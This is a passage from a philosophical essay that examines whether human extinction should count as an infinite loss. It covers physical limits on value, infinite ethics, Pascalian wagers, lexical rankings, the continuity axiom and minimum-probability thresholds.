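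Sandberg and Manheim reply that values matter only insofar as they affect choices, and that finite numbers can reproduce any ranking of finitely many outcomes. (They extend this to lexical preferences and claim that probabilities below some minimum should not affect decisions.) If the second person replaced infinity with 1,000, the ranking would stay the same, and so would every choice between outcomes that were certain.

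The two sets of scores lead to different choices under risk. Suppose people can avoid near-extinction only by accepting a one-in-a-million chance of extinction. The first set scores near-extinction as a loss of 100 and extinction as a loss of 1,000, so the gamble has an expected loss of 0.001 and is much better than the certain loss. The second set scores extinction as an infinite loss, so the gamble has an infinite expected loss and is much worse. Replacing infinity with a larger finite number doesn't remove the disagreement, because someone who uses that number would still accept a small enough risk of extinction, while someone who scores extinction as infinitely bad would not.

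Sandberg and Manheim also argue that a physical brain or computer has too few states to represent an infinite value. They compare claiming otherwise to claiming to understand infinity because one can draw an 8 sideways. But a person can follow the rule "never risk extinction for any other benefit" without storing any large number, and this rule treats extinction as infinitely bad for practical purposes. The rule may be unreasonable, as it would be if every available option carried some risk, but that problem doesn't come from the brain's limited number of states.

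Infinite numbers can also be well behaved. *Evaluating the Infinite* (Ord 2025) uses the hyperreal numbers, which include the ordinary numbers and infinite ones such as ω, ω + 5 and 2ω, all of different sizes. If a painless extinction were a loss of ω, an agonizing one could be a loss of ω + 5, so the extra pain would still count. This removes one of the stranger consequences of calling extinction infinitely bad, but it requires giving up continuity in its ordinary form.

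But hyperreal numbers don't make anything in a finite world infinitely bad. Ord uses them to add up infinitely many finite amounts, and a finite list of finite amounts still has a finite total in his system. Someone who uses them to describe extinction in a finite world as infinitely bad therefore has to say which loss is infinite. If a single death were a loss of ω, every fatal car crash would be infinitely bad, and if a single missing year of human life were, every death that came a year early would be too. The infinite loss could only be the end of humanity as a whole, counted in addition to all the deaths and missing years.

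Both the argument from sums and the argument from states assume that no single moment, state or event is infinitely bad by itself. This is an assumption about value, and nothing in physics rules out the alternative. It is still a reasonable assumption, and it raises a problem for Schell, who counted the unborn generations as a separate loss but never explained why a finite number of them should make the loss infinite.

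Schell could respond with his claim that no standard can measure humanity's worth. Sandberg and Manheim doubt that values are ever incomparable, but they argue that incomparability wouldn't help his case. Even if nobody could compare bananas with blueberries, two blueberries would still be better than one, so people could rank some outcomes. A finite set of outcomes that people can only partly rank always has at least one that no other outcome is worse than, and it may have several. Extinction would then be unranked against some other evils, but that wouldn't make it infinitely worse than them.

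### Beyond the Earth

As long as everyone lives on Earth, the suffering that extinction would cause is limited to what can happen on one planet. But extinction is also bad because of the future it prevents, and that future might have included life on other planets. Someone could therefore accept that the Earth has room for only 10^19 person-years without accepting that figure as a limit on the loss.

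Sandberg and Manheim first consider how far the economy could grow if humanity spread through the galaxy. The world produces about $100 trillion of goods and services a year. At 2% annual growth, that amount would be 10^860 times as large after 100,000 years. But nothing travels faster than light, and the Milky Way is about 100,000 light-years across, so people could at best settle this one galaxy in that time. Suppose, unrealistically, that they immediately turned its entire mass into human bodies. At 70 kilograms each, there would be about 4 × 10^40 people. If each produced $1 million a year for 100,000 years, the total would be $4 × 10^51, a return of only about 0.08% a year on everything humanity could invest today. Even if each produced $10^100 a year, the return would be about 0.3%.

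After that, the speed of light would still limit growth. The volume within reach grows at most with the cube of time, so multiplying the time by ten multiplies the volume by at most a thousand. Growth at any fixed annual percentage, however small, would eventually exceed this limit.

A shortage of matter and space stops the growth. The limit on information is far looser, since an economy growing by 2% a year would take more than 10^135 years to reach a number with 3 × 10^133 digits. For practical questions about how good or bad the future could be, the number of people the matter could support is therefore a more useful limit than the number of states. A population of 4 × 10^40 people lasting a billion years would have 4 × 10^49 person-years, a finite total about 4 × 10^30 times the limit for the Earth.

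Most other galaxies are out of reach forever because the expansion of space is speeding up. To simplify, if all cosmic distances double in every period, a beam of light that crosses one unit of distance in the first period will cross a stretch in the second that was only half a unit wide at the start. In the third it will cross a stretch that was a quarter of a unit wide, and so on. Even if the beam travels forever, it will never get past anything that was 2 units away when it set out. Sandberg and Manheim put the real boundary at about 14.5 billion light-years, much closer than the edge of the observable universe at 46.5 billion.

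This boundary depends on dark energy, the unexplained cause of the acceleration. It exists if the ratio of pressure to density, for whatever dominates the universe, stays below −1/3. Sandberg and Manheim cite a measurement of −0.98 ± 0.06 for dark energy. They mention theories in which this ratio changes over time, but they knew of no evidence for or against them. New measurements could therefore weaken this part of the argument.

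If there were no boundary, people could still have settled only a finite region by any given date, so an infinite total would require infinite time. Current theories don't seem to allow that either. Sandberg and Manheim expect ordinary matter to decay and black holes to evaporate, until only isolated particles remain. The physicist Freeman Dyson proposed that a civilization could do an unlimited amount of thinking with a limited supply of energy by hibernating for longer and longer periods as the universe cooled. This works only if the temperature keeps falling, but in a universe whose expansion is accelerating, faint radiation keeps it above a certain level. Correcting errors at that temperature takes energy, which eventually runs out.

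Faster-than-light travel would remove the boundary, but it would also make time travel possible, which causes its own difficulties. Sandberg and Manheim conclude that several independent parts of physics would have to be wrong before people could settle an ever larger region forever. If they are right, there is a limit on what extinction could prevent, though it is enormously higher than it would be for the Earth alone.

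### What lies out of reach

Wilkinson writes in *Aggregation in an infinite, relativistic universe* that, according to current physics, the universe beyond the boundary probably goes on forever and will contain infinitely many morally valuable events. If so, the argument from sums fails for the universe as a whole, because N is no longer finite.

An infinite world might make human extinction no loss at all, rather than an infinite one. Bostrom (2011), in *Infinite Ethics*, points out that a world with infinitely many happy and unhappy people contains infinite amounts of both good and bad, and that adding or subtracting a finite amount changes neither total. Anyone who judges acts by these totals has to say that ending world hunger and causing a famine are equally good. By the same reasoning, the universe would contain just as much good if humans went extinct as if they survived.

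Sandberg and Manheim answer that people can't affect anything beyond the boundary, so what lies there has no bearing on their decisions. Tarsney and Wilkinson (2022), in *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, explain how a comparison of two worlds can leave it out, by adding up the differences place by place instead of comparing the totals. Suppose there are infinitely many inhabited planets, each worth 1 except the Earth, which is worth 10 if humanity survives and 0 if it doesn't. Both totals are infinite, but the world where humanity survives is better by 10.

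| | Earth | Second planet | Third planet | All the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity survives | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 each |
| Humanity dies out | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 each |
| Difference | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 each |

Both rows have an infinite total, but the differences between them add up to 10, so survival is better by 10, as it would be if the Earth were the only planet. Tarsney and Wilkinson say that almost every serious proposal for ranking infinite worlds agrees with this method in such cases. The method also answers Bostrom's objection to counting only what people can affect, which was that people would have a duty to do good even though doing so didn't make the world better. If the differences determine which world is better, doing good does make the world better, even though the total stays the same.

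The reply is convincing for distant galaxies but less straightforward for the very distant future. After the last stars have gone, random fluctuations might occasionally put particles together into something that briefly works like a thinking brain. Over infinite time there could be infinitely many of these "Boltzmann brains". Sandberg and Manheim argue that nothing people do now can change how many there will be or what they will experience, unless someone could destroy space-time itself. Then no such brains would ever form, and the decision would affect infinitely many of them. Such a catastrophe would go far beyond human extinction, and whether it was better or worse than extinction alone would depend on whether the brains' experiences would have been mostly good.

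When Manheim announced the paper in an online post, *The Upper Limit of Value*, one reader raised another objection. In an infinite universe there are probably infinitely many exact copies of each person, and some decision theorists think that people should choose as though their choice settled what every copy of them does. The reader argued that, if so, each choice makes a difference in infinitely many places. In their paper, Sandberg and Manheim say that it seems "a bit perverse" to use such theories to argue that value isn't finite, because people usually defend them by pointing to their good consequences in ordinary cases.

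A more direct answer starts from the reader's own example of a choice with infinite effects, which was whether to eat a sandwich. If infinitely many copies make every choice infinitely important, that doesn't distinguish extinction from eating a sandwich, and people still need a way to say that extinction matters more. The obvious way is to compare the effects per copy, which are finite.

### If the physics is wrong

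All these limits depend on physics that may be mistaken. Many successful theories of the past turned out to be false, and the limits on information involve how gravity and quantum mechanics fit together, which physicists don't fully understand. Sandberg and Manheim say they can't refute this objection, but they give two reasons to doubt its force. New theories usually build on old ones, as Einstein's did on Newton's, and they have added limits, such as the speed of light, more often than they have removed them.

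These are good reasons to think the limits are probably real. The trouble is that "probably" isn't enough. One reader of *The Upper Limit of Value* put the chance that physics is wrong about finiteness at more than 0.1%. If there is a 0.1% chance that humanity could achieve infinite value, and otherwise its future is worth some finite amount F, the expected value is

0.001 × ∞ + 0.999 × F = ∞

The result is the same however large F is, and for any probability above zero. Bostrom thinks that reasonable people should give some probability to current physics being wrong in this way. He adds that the expected value may be undefined instead of infinite, because the unknown physics might also allow infinite harm, and infinity minus infinity has no definite answer. Even if nothing can travel faster than light, our influence might not be finite, since in some models of the universe a slower-than-light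 influence eventually reaches infinitely many places. Ord likewise says that infinities return unless people are *absolutely certain* that the future is finite.

Manheim replied to the reader that physics would have to be wrong in very specific ways. If a theory fails, its replacement must also allow infinite value. This is true, and it lowers the probability, but not necessarily by much. If three independent parts of physics each had a one-in-ten chance of being wrong, the chance that all three were wrong would be 0.1%. In any case, the formula gives the same answer even for a chance of one in a trillion.

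Another of Manheim's replies concerns what he and Sandberg call "conditional infinities", where the infinite value exists only if the unlikely physics is true. Anyone who lets that possibility decide everything has to stake all expected value on it and ignore the vast finite value that almost certainly exists. Manheim wrote that this "seems difficult" to him.

Manheim describes what follows from maximizing expected value when infinities are possible. Everyone should find that result hard to accept, but he hasn't found a mistake in the reasoning behind it. The reply succeeds only if there is an independent reason not to maximize expected value in this case.

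Sandberg and Manheim argue that a common reason for following expected value doesn't apply to uncertainty about the laws of physics. A person who prefers $100 for certain to a 60% chance of $200 may change her mind if she expects many similar offers, because the gamble will almost certainly pay more over a long series. But people can't gamble repeatedly on the laws of physics, because there is only one universe, and its laws either allow infinite value or don't. The argument is sound, but it removes one reason for following expected value without showing what people should do instead. Many decisions about extinction are also one-off gambles, so anyone who rejects expected value for uncertainty about physics needs to explain why it should still apply to those decisions.

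Ignoring small probabilities doesn't work well either. Bostrom notes that the cutoff would have to be low enough for people to keep worrying about accidents at nuclear reactors. He thinks the world is more likely to be infinite than any particular reactor is to melt down, so a cutoff that left the risk of a meltdown in consideration would leave in the possibility of an infinite world too. He also considers ignoring infinite possibilities however likely they are. To show the problem with this, he imagines an official who has to fund one of two groups of physicists, the first studying a theory on which the world is infinite and the second a theory on which it is finite. The first group's proposal is slightly better, but the official has to fund the second, because he may not consider any world in which the first group is right.

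Giving infinite possibilities absolute priority is hardly more attractive. Bostrom describes a rule of first maximizing the probability of infinite good minus the probability of infinite bad, and considering finite values only to break ties. Under this rule, an act that raised the chance of infinite good by 0.00000000000001 percentage points would be right even if it was certain to destroy a million human species.

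In a later comment on *The Upper Limit of Value*, Manheim said that the remaining objections have little or no effect on decisions, since most choices don't involve infinities. He may be right about most choices, but extinction is the most likely exception. Bostrom imagines that humanity's descendants might discover new physics that lets them create infinitely many people. However unlikely this is, it could happen only if humanity survives. Tarsney and Wilkinson think that any infinite effects of present actions almost certainly lie in the far future, where extinction would make the greatest difference.

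The objection from unknown physics gives some support to the view that no finite number measures what is at stake in extinction. But only the expected loss may be infinite, and extinction isn't unique in that respect. Suppose that humanity has a 1-in-1,000 chance of eventually achieving infinite good, and that a war that kills 99% of people has a 1% chance of leading to permanent collapse. Extinction removes the whole chance of infinite good, while the war removes a hundredth of it. Both have an infinite expected loss, and so would an election result that made collapse very slightly more likely.

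The remedy is again to compare the probabilities. If infinite good is worth ω in Ord's system, extinction is an expected loss of 0.001ω and the war an expected loss of 0.00001ω, so extinction is a hundred times as bad. The finite calculation with a 1% chance of collapse gave almost the same ratio, 99, for the same reason.

The possibility of infinite harm could make extinction rank above survival. If survival brings a 0.2% chance of infinite good and a 0.1% chance of infinite bad, Bostrom's rule favors survival by 0.1 percentage points. If the chances were swapped, the rule would favor extinction, however good the finite part of humanity's future would be.

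## Whether one outcome can be worse than any amount of another

If extinction has a value of minus infinity, a one-in-a-million chance of it is as bad in expectation as certain extinction, because a millionth of infinity is still infinite. Ordinary arithmetic therefore gives no guidance about risks of extinction. Anyone who thinks extinction is infinitely bad must either accept this or rank those risks in some other way, which means giving up a standard axiom of decision theory.

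### When every option is infinitely bad

If extinction has a value of −∞ and every other outcome has a finite value, any option with a nonzero chance of extinction has an expected value of −∞, no matter how small that chance is or how large the option's benefits are.

Philosophers know this problem best from Pascal's Wager. In the seventeenth century, Blaise Pascal argued that people should try to believe in God because believers will receive an infinite reward if God exists. Even a small chance of that reward has infinite expected value, while nonbelievers can hope only for finite goods. The philosopher Alan Hájek (2003), in *Waging War on Pascal's Wager*, called this "too good to be true". His main objection, which Hájek and Jackson, in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, restate, is that the argument supports almost anything. Suppose someone tosses a coin and will wager for God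 only if it lands heads. If not wagering has a finite value f, the expected value of the toss is

1/2 × ∞ + 1/2 × f = ∞

which is the same as for wagering outright. It is the same again if the person will wager only after winning a lottery with a million tickets. Rendall (2017), in *Pascalian Wagering and Catastrophic Risk*, quotes Hájek's example of someone who ignores the Wager and goes out for a hamburger. That person might still end up believing in God, so the hamburger also has infinite expected value. Bartha (2007), in *Taking Stock of Infinite Value*, counts this among the two most compelling recent objections to the Wager.

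If extinction is infinitely bad, all the options that carry any risk of it tie for worst. This wouldn't matter if some option carried no risk, because that option would have a finite value and would be better than all the others. But no option seems to be free of risk. Schell thought that people could never unlearn how to build nuclear weapons. Even if they could, asteroids would remain a threat.

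Measures to prevent extinction might also cause it. In *Pascal and decision theory*, Elster (2003) imagines a plausible model of the atmosphere in which global warming will wipe out humanity unless people drastically cut their use of fossil fuels. It seems to follow that they should do so, since no finite gain could outweigh a real possibility of extinction. But suppose there is also a plausible model of society in which the cut leads to economic collapse, nuclear war and a nuclear winter that kills everyone. The same reasoning then rules out both courses. Elster compares this to the "many gods" objection to Pascal, that some other god might punish exactly the people who believe in Pascal's.

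The philosopher Neil Manson had already used a similar story, in which emission cuts cause a worldwide depression, militarist governments come to power and a nuclear war follows. Turner and Hartzell (2004), in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, explain that he was arguing against what he called the "catastrophe principle", which says that the mere possibility of an activity causing a catastrophe justifies precautions against it. Manson objected that, for all anyone knows, the precautions might cause a catastrophe too. Turner and Hartzell consider requiring some evidence of danger first, but point out that a strict requirement would make the principle useless in the uncertain cases it was meant for. A mild requirement wouldn't help with Elster's example, because both of his models are plausible.

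Rendall gives the example of the United States abandoning its climate commitments and burning as much fossil fuel as it could. This might set off runaway warming, but it might also provoke a backlash that brought the country's first Green government to power, or persuade benevolent aliens to intervene. These possibilities are far from equally likely, but if the loss from extinction were literally infinite, their likelihoods would make no difference to the expected value. Rendall holds that the loss would be "enormous" but finite, so probabilities still matter. Both raising and cutting emissions might end in permanent catastrophe, but raising them is much more likely to. He thinks this also justifies Jonas's rule of giving priority to warnings, provided people apply it only to the few dangers, such as nuclear war and climate change, where they have good reason to think one course riskier than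 the other.

This is sensible advice. The problem of ties shows that people can't put extinction at −∞ and also choose by expected value in the usual way. It doesn't by itself show that the loss is finite, because a defender of infinite loss can keep the infinity and use a different rule for choosing.

### Extinction, torture and endless misery

Assigning extinction a value of −∞ causes a problem even when nothing is uncertain, because an extinction that begins with the torture of everyone alive then counts as no worse than a painless one. Pascal welcomed the corresponding result for heaven, that nothing could make it better. Hájek and Jackson quote his remark that "Unity added to infinity adds nothing to it", which fits the view that salvation is the best thing possible. But someone can think extinction is terrible and still think that added suffering would make it worse.

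Conservationists face a similar difficulty if they call nature priceless. In *The natural environment is valuable but not infinitely valuable*, Colyvan, Justus and Regan (2010) point out that if mangrove forests had infinite value, saving a large forest would be no better than saving a small one. If the survival of a species had infinite value, protecting it would be no better than doing nothing, as long as it had some chance of surviving anyway. They sympathize with the wish to stop people from trading nature away for money, but they think treating its value as infinite would severely hinder conservation.

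Comparing extinction with endless misery is harder still. Humanity might survive under a tyranny that makes every life wretched and never ends. If this outcome also has a value of −∞, it is exactly as bad as extinction, and people have no reason to prefer one to the other. If the tyranny instead ends after a billion years, its badness is presumably finite, and a painless extinction today would be infinitely worse than a billion years of universal torment. I doubt that many people who call extinction an infinite loss would accept either conclusion. To avoid both, they need to allow infinite losses of different sizes or admit that a finite amount of misery can be worse than extinction.

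### Ranking options by the chance of extinction

The obvious remedy, as before, is to compare the probabilities directly. Hájek and Jackson mention a proposal to do this for Pascal's Wager by adding the premise that people should maximize their probability of wagering for God. The corresponding rule for extinction is to choose the option with the lowest probability of extinction, and to consider other goods only when those probabilities are equal.

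Here is how the rule would work for three invented climate policies:

| Policy | Chance of extinction | Other expected benefits |
|---|---|---|
| High emissions | 0.3% | 50 |
| Emission cuts | 0.1% | 20 |
| Emission cuts with help for workers | 0.1% | 30 |

If extinction has a value of −∞, all three policies tie. Under the rule, the high-emissions policy comes last despite having the largest benefits, and the help for workers decides between the other two. The rule also answers Elster, at least in principle, because people can ask whether warming or economic collapse is more likely to kill everyone. So Rendall's advice about emissions doesn't require the loss to be finite.

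To extend the two-number ranking of extinction and headaches to uncertain outcomes, people work out the expected value of each number separately. The first number is 1 if humanity dies out and 0 if it doesn't, so its expected value is the probability of extinction. They then compare the first expected values, and compare the second only if the first are equal.

Steel and Bartha (2023), in *Trade-offs and the precautionary principle*, use a lexical ranking to work out how people should divide resources among several catastrophic risks. Critics had thought the precautionary principle could not explain how to do this. In the simplest case, a government that can fund either asteroid defense or pandemic prevention should choose whichever reduces the total chance of extinction more.

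Another way to repair the arithmetic is to use infinite numbers that differ in size. The computer scientist Daniel Lehmann does this in *Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization*, but he counts one value as larger than another only if the gap between them is more than an infinitesimal fraction of the larger. Suppose humanity's survival is worth ω, an infinite number. A policy with a 99.9% chance of survival is worth 0.999ω, and one with a 99.8% chance is worth 0.998ω. The gap is about a thousandth of the larger value, so the first policy is better. But if two policies both have a 99.9% chance of survival and one also brings 5 units of some other good, Lehmann's method treats them as equally good, because 5 is an infinitesimal fraction of 0.999ω.

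Lehmann defends this kind of indifference with the example of a lottery for a week in Hawaii. He sees nothing irrational in a buyer who thinks only of the trip and doesn't care whether the losing tickets win a magazine. This seems right about the lottery, but indifference is much less attractive if the 5 units are a cure for malaria. Two policies with the same risk of extinction surely aren't equally good if only one of them cures malaria, so it is better here to let other goods break ties.

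*Evaluating the Infinite* uses hyperreal numbers, in which the extra 5 still makes a difference because 0.999ω + 5 is larger than 0.999ω. Ord notes that lists of numbers compared in dictionary order can replace the hyperreals for some purposes, with the pair (b, a) standing for bω + a. But the hyperreals also include sizes between the finite numbers and the multiples of ω, such as the square root of ω, which is infinite but infinitely smaller than ω.

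These numbers can also separate extinction from endless misery, which tie if both are valued at −∞. Suppose extinction is a loss of ω and endless misery a loss of 2ω. Then a 40% chance of endless misery is an expected loss of 0.8ω, which is better than certain extinction, and a 60% chance is an expected loss of 1.2ω, which is worse. The ranking at least depends on the probability, as it should.

It is hard to know which infinite number to assign to extinction. The number for endless misery comes from a loss of 2 a year forever. In a finite world, extinction doesn't involve an endless series of losses, so someone has to choose its number directly, and the choice matters greatly. If extinction were a loss of √ω instead of ω, even a one-in-a-trillion chance of endless misery would be worse than certain extinction. Ord himself says that we lack a principled reason for using ω as the unit of the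 infinite.

### What continuity requires

These repairs all have the same problem. If extinction is lexically worse than everything else, no other benefit can justify even the smallest added risk of it. Suppose a new drug would cure a billion people of chronic migraine but raise the chance of extinction by one in a trillion. People would have to refuse the drug, even if the added chance were only one in a googol (a 1 followed by a hundred zeros).

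The continuity axiom rules this out. It requires some gamble between the best and the worst of three outcomes to be exactly as good as the middle one. Hájek and Jackson explain it by imagining a dial that sets the probability. If the three outcomes are an ordinary day, a headache and extinction, the dial sets the chance of extinction rather than an ordinary day. With the dial at 1, extinction is certain, which is far worse than a headache. Turning the dial down improves the gamble, and continuity requires that at some setting it is exactly as good as the headache.

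On a lexical ranking, no probability makes the gamble and the headache equally bad. The gamble is worse at every probability above zero, whether one in ten or one in a trillion, and better at zero. An arbitrarily small change in probability can therefore reverse a person's judgment.

People's everyday behavior seems to fit continuity, even when the worst outcome is death. Suppose a woman drives across town to save $20 on a lamp she could buy next door, despite a tiny chance of a fatal crash. She wouldn't go if the chance were one in ten. Somewhere in between, there should be a chance of death at which the drive is just barely worth it. Colyvan and colleagues cite such trade-offs between safety and convenience or profit as evidence that people don't treat even a human life as infinitely valuable.

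They think "trade-offs between all outcomes must be possible" in any sensible theory, and they argue that lexical rankings break down under uncertainty because they don't allow this. In one of their examples, a minute chance of saving two endangered species might count as better than the certainty of saving one. This follows only if two species are lexically better than one, which is an odd ranking. If the value of species simply adds up, a one-in-a-thousand chance of saving two is worth 0.002 species, far less than the certainty of saving one. But their broader objection still applies. If species are lexically more important than money, a one-in-a-trillion improvement in one species' chances of survival is worth more than any sum of money.

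### How a defender can reject the axiom

Someone who thinks extinction is lexically worse than everything else can accept what the driver does. Continuity is a claim about every set of three ranked outcomes, so one exception makes it false. Everyday choices support it for lamps, headaches and single deaths, but they don't show that it holds for extinction. When the driver dies, other people carry on, and so does some of what she cared about. Schell's point about the frame of life was that this isn't true of extinction.

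It is also hard to see what is irrational about a lexical ranking. If someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, a trader can charge her for each swap until she is back to the drink she started with. This can't happen to someone with a lexical ranking, because she ranks all her options in one fixed order. According to Stefánsson's *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle* (2024), a lexical model satisfies every axiom of expected utility theory except continuity.

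Lehmann defends violating the continuity axiom with a medical example. A patient will die within weeks unless she has an operation, which will give her a long and happy life if it succeeds and kill her at once if it fails. Suppose she would choose the operation at *any* chance of success above zero, because a few more weeks seem insignificant to her compared with a long life. This violates continuity, since no chance of success would make the operation exactly as good as waiting. Lehmann denies that she is irrational, though he does not object to patients who would refuse once the odds became bad enough.

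He is probably right that her preferences are coherent. They are harder to sympathize with if the chance of success is one in a trillion, because then she gives up her last weeks with her family for almost nothing. The example is appealing because readers imagine an operation's chance of success as something like one in a hundred. Similarly, "No risk of extinction is acceptable" may sound right partly because people imagine risks large enough to worry about.

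Lehmann also distinguishes his view from the view that outcomes can get better or worse without limit. Robert Aumann had argued that there must be a limit to how good outcomes can be, because otherwise, for any tiny probability, some prize would be so good that people should trade a long and happy life for that chance of winning it, and die if they lost. Lehmann replies that this is an objection to a scale with no top. A long and happy life could be infinitely better than death and still be the best possible outcome. Similarly, someone can think extinction is infinitely bad without believing that every outcome has a worse one below it.

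Ord mentions another response, which is to keep the axiom but allow infinitesimal probabilities. If near-extinction is a loss of 100 and extinction a loss of ω, then a 100/ω chance of extinction has an expected loss of (100/ω) × ω = 100, the same as near-extinction. This technically satisfies the axiom, but it wouldn't help anyone decide about the migraine drug, since one in a trillion is small but not infinitesimal.

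The lexical rule does better in practice than it first appears to, because lesser disasters often make extinction more likely. In an earlier example, people could save 99% of humanity only by accepting a one-in-a-million chance of extinction, and the rule seemed to forbid this. But if the survivors of the disaster had a 1% chance of dying out, allowing it would carry ten thousand times the risk of extinction, and the rule would favor accepting the one-in-a-million chance. Someone who followed the rule would also have strong reasons to prevent wars, famines and plagues.

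But they would be the wrong reasons. A famine in a small, isolated country might have no noticeable effect on humanity's chances, and its victims would then count at most as a tiebreaker between policies that carried the same risk of extinction. Such ties would hardly ever occur, because almost any large policy presumably changes that risk by a trillionth or so. Whether that tiny change was up or down would settle nearly everything governments do.

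A natural compromise is to ignore very small differences in extinction risk. If the risks of two options differ by less than one in a million, for example, people could treat them as tied and choose the one with the greater benefit.

| Option | Added chance of extinction | Other benefits |
|---|---|---|
| A | None | 0 |
| B | 0.6 in a million | 1 |
| C | 1.2 in a million | 2 |

B beats A because the difference in risk is too small to count and B has the greater benefit. C beats B for the same reason. But A beats C because the difference in risk between them is more than one in a million. People who chose this way would have choices that form a cycle, like those of the person with the tea, coffee and juice. Stefánsson includes choice cycles and paralysis among the dangers of modelling the precautionary principle with lexical utilities. In this example, ignoring small differences in risk causes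 the cycle, and counting them brings back a kind of paralysis, in which people can't do anything useful that adds a trillionth to the risk.

A fixed limit would avoid the cycle. If people ruled out every option that added one in a million or more to the risk and chose among the rest by their benefits, they would choose B. But they would then accept a small risk of extinction for an ordinary benefit, which the lexical view forbids.

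### Finite numbers for a lexical ranking

Sandberg and Manheim think that a lexical ranking doesn't need infinite numbers, because the world is finite. If there can never be more than a certain number of bananas, a human life can be better than any possible number of them without being infinitely valuable, as long as it is worth more than the maximum number.

They suppose that there are three goods, with A lexically better than B and B lexically better than C. Let M be the largest number of any one of these goods that the world could contain, and let N_A, N_B and N_C be the numbers that it does contain. They score each world as

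N_C + N_B × (M + 1) + N_A × (M² + 1)

and say that the scores match the lexical ranking exactly. As printed, the formula doesn't work in general. If M is 1, a world with one A scores 1² + 1 = 2, while a world with one B and one C scores 2 + 1 = 3. The second world comes out better, although the first contains an A and the second doesn't. A larger M doesn't help. If the world can hold M of the second good, those alone score M × (M + 1) = M² + M, which is more than M² + 1 whenever M is at least 2.

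The mistake is easy to correct by making the third weight (M + 1)² instead of M² + 1. The most that B and C can then score together is

M × (M + 1) + M = M² + 2M

which is exactly 1 less than (M + 1)². When M is 9, the weights are 1, 10 and 100, and the scores are ordinary three-digit numbers. A world with one A scores 100, and a world with nine Bs and nine Cs scores 99. The number of As is the hundreds digit, and no combination of tens and units can make up for a missing hundred. More goods simply need more digits.

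Large but finite values can represent a lexical preference when the amount of matter is limited. Sandberg and Manheim calculate that the matter in the Milky Way would make about 2 × 10^43 bananas or 3 × 10^45 blueberries. If human lives are lexically better than bananas, and bananas are lexically better than blueberries, a life need only be worth about 6 × 10^88 blueberries, which is less than a googol.

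When harms come in whole numbers, the argument doesn't need a limit on how many there can be. Suppose n headaches together have a badness of 1 − 1/2^n, so one headache has a badness of 1/2, two have 3/4 and three have 7/8. Suppose also that extinction has a badness of 1. More headaches are always worse than fewer, but no number of them is as bad as extinction. So an outcome can be lexically worse than a lesser harm, in the sense of being worse than any amount of it, even though the outcome's badness is finite.

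That answer holds only when people know what will happen. Suppose that extinction is A, near-extinction is B and a headache is C, that the scores now measure badness, and that M is 9. Extinction scores 100 and near-extinction scores 10. A 5% chance of extinction then has an expected score of 5, so it is less bad than certain near-extinction. On the lexical ranking, any chance of extinction is worse. In general, with the corrected weights, a chance p of A has an expected score of p × (M + 1)², while a certain B scores M + 1. The chance of A has the lower score whenever

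p < 1/(M + 1)

The same is true of goods, where a chance of A below 1/(M + 1) is worse than a guaranteed B. The headache scale has the same problem. It scores a one-in-four chance of extinction at 1/4 and one headache at 1/2, so it treats that chance of extinction as less bad than the headache. These particular numbers would therefore be a poor guide to risk.

### Whether there is a smallest probability

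Giving extinction a higher finite score doesn't remove this problem, because a low enough chance of extinction still raises it. Sandberg and Manheim treat probabilities separately, arguing that people should disregard any below a certain minimum.

Sandberg and Manheim imagine a man called Robert, who can have $1 for certain or a 10^−100 chance of $100 billion. If he chooses the gamble and it pays off, his bank statement will show the money, and his friends and the newspapers will confirm it. They suppose that this evidence favors his having won by odds of 10^50 to 1. His initial odds were so low that he should still believe, at odds of about 10^50 to 1, that there has been some mistake. They think it absurd for him to give up a dollar for something he could never rationally believe had happened.

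From this they conclude that if an outcome is possible, some possible evidence would convince a rational observer that it had occurred. The amount of evidence is limited because the physical world is limited. They generously put the limit at odds of about e^(10^123) to 1, where the first number is the number of possible quantum states of the visible universe. They regard any probability too low for evidence of that strength to overcome as meaningless for decisions.

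Robert's case is less general than it looks. If someone tosses a coin 400 times and writes down the results, the probability of that exact sequence is about 4 × 10^−121, far lower than Robert's chance of winning. Anyone who watched would still be right to believe the record. A mistake could have produced any of a vast number of wrong sequences, so it would be an extraordinary coincidence if it had produced this one. A false bank statement for $100 billion needs no such coincidence. So whether people can believe in an improbable event depends on how else the evidence could have arisen, and a probability like 10^−100 isn't by itself too small to believe. Their much lower limit survives this objection, because the probability of any sequence of 400 tosses is still far above it.

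Extinction is an awkward case for the principle because no human could ever have evidence that it *had* occurred. If the principle required an actual human observer, people could ignore extinction even when it was very likely. Sandberg and Manheim would presumably say that the observer can be hypothetical, or that people could see an asteroid coming. That is reasonable, but then the test concerns evidence that could exist in principle. The absurdity of Robert's choice depended on what he himself could come to believe, so it provides less support for this version of the test.

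The principle also needs a rule for which outcomes to group together, so that people add up their chances before applying the minimum. The chance of extinction is the sum of its chances on each day and from each cause. If people split it finely enough, every part could fall below the minimum even though the total was well above it.

Even if a minimum probability exists, a further problem arises because people usually choose between two risks. Suppose one policy has a 10% chance of ending in extinction and another has a very slightly higher chance. Both probabilities are far above any minimum, but the difference between them could be arbitrarily small. With any finite score for extinction, a modest benefit will outweigh the difference if it is small enough, but under the lexical ranking it will not.

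To match the lexical ranking, Sandberg and Manheim would need a smallest *difference* between probabilities. They might get one from their separate observation that a system with a finite number of states can represent only a finite number of values. If that applies to the probabilities people use, there must be a smallest gap between any two of them.

A finite badness for extinction can produce exactly the same choices as a lexical ranking if there is a smallest possible difference between probabilities and a limit on the total of all other harms. Suppose people can use only whole numbers of trillionths as probabilities, and all other harms total at most 1,000 units. If extinction has a badness of 2 × 10^15, each additional trillionth of risk adds 2,000 to the expected loss, more than all the other harms combined. People who maximized expected value on this scale would always choose the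 option with the lowest chance of extinction, and would consider other harms only to break ties.

So Sandberg and Manheim's claim can be made to hold under risk, but anyone using these numbers would have to refuse the migraine drug, just as they would if extinction were infinitely bad. A finite loss allows trade-offs in practice only if it is small enough given the benefits and probabilities people actually face. For example, on Bostrom's count of 10^16 future lives, an added extinction risk of one in a trillion would mean losing 10,000 lives on average, and curing a billion people of chronic migraine might well be worth that.

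## Whether the expected loss can be infinite when every outcome is finite

The expected loss from a gamble can be infinite even if every possible outcome is only finitely bad. This can happen when there is an endless series of possible disasters, each worse and less likely than the one before. If they don't become rarer fast enough, the sum of each disaster's probability times its badness grows without limit. The economist Martin Weitzman made this point about climate change with a result he called the dismal theorem. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), he argued that ordinary scientific uncertainty produces series of this kind.

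### Utility when people have almost nothing

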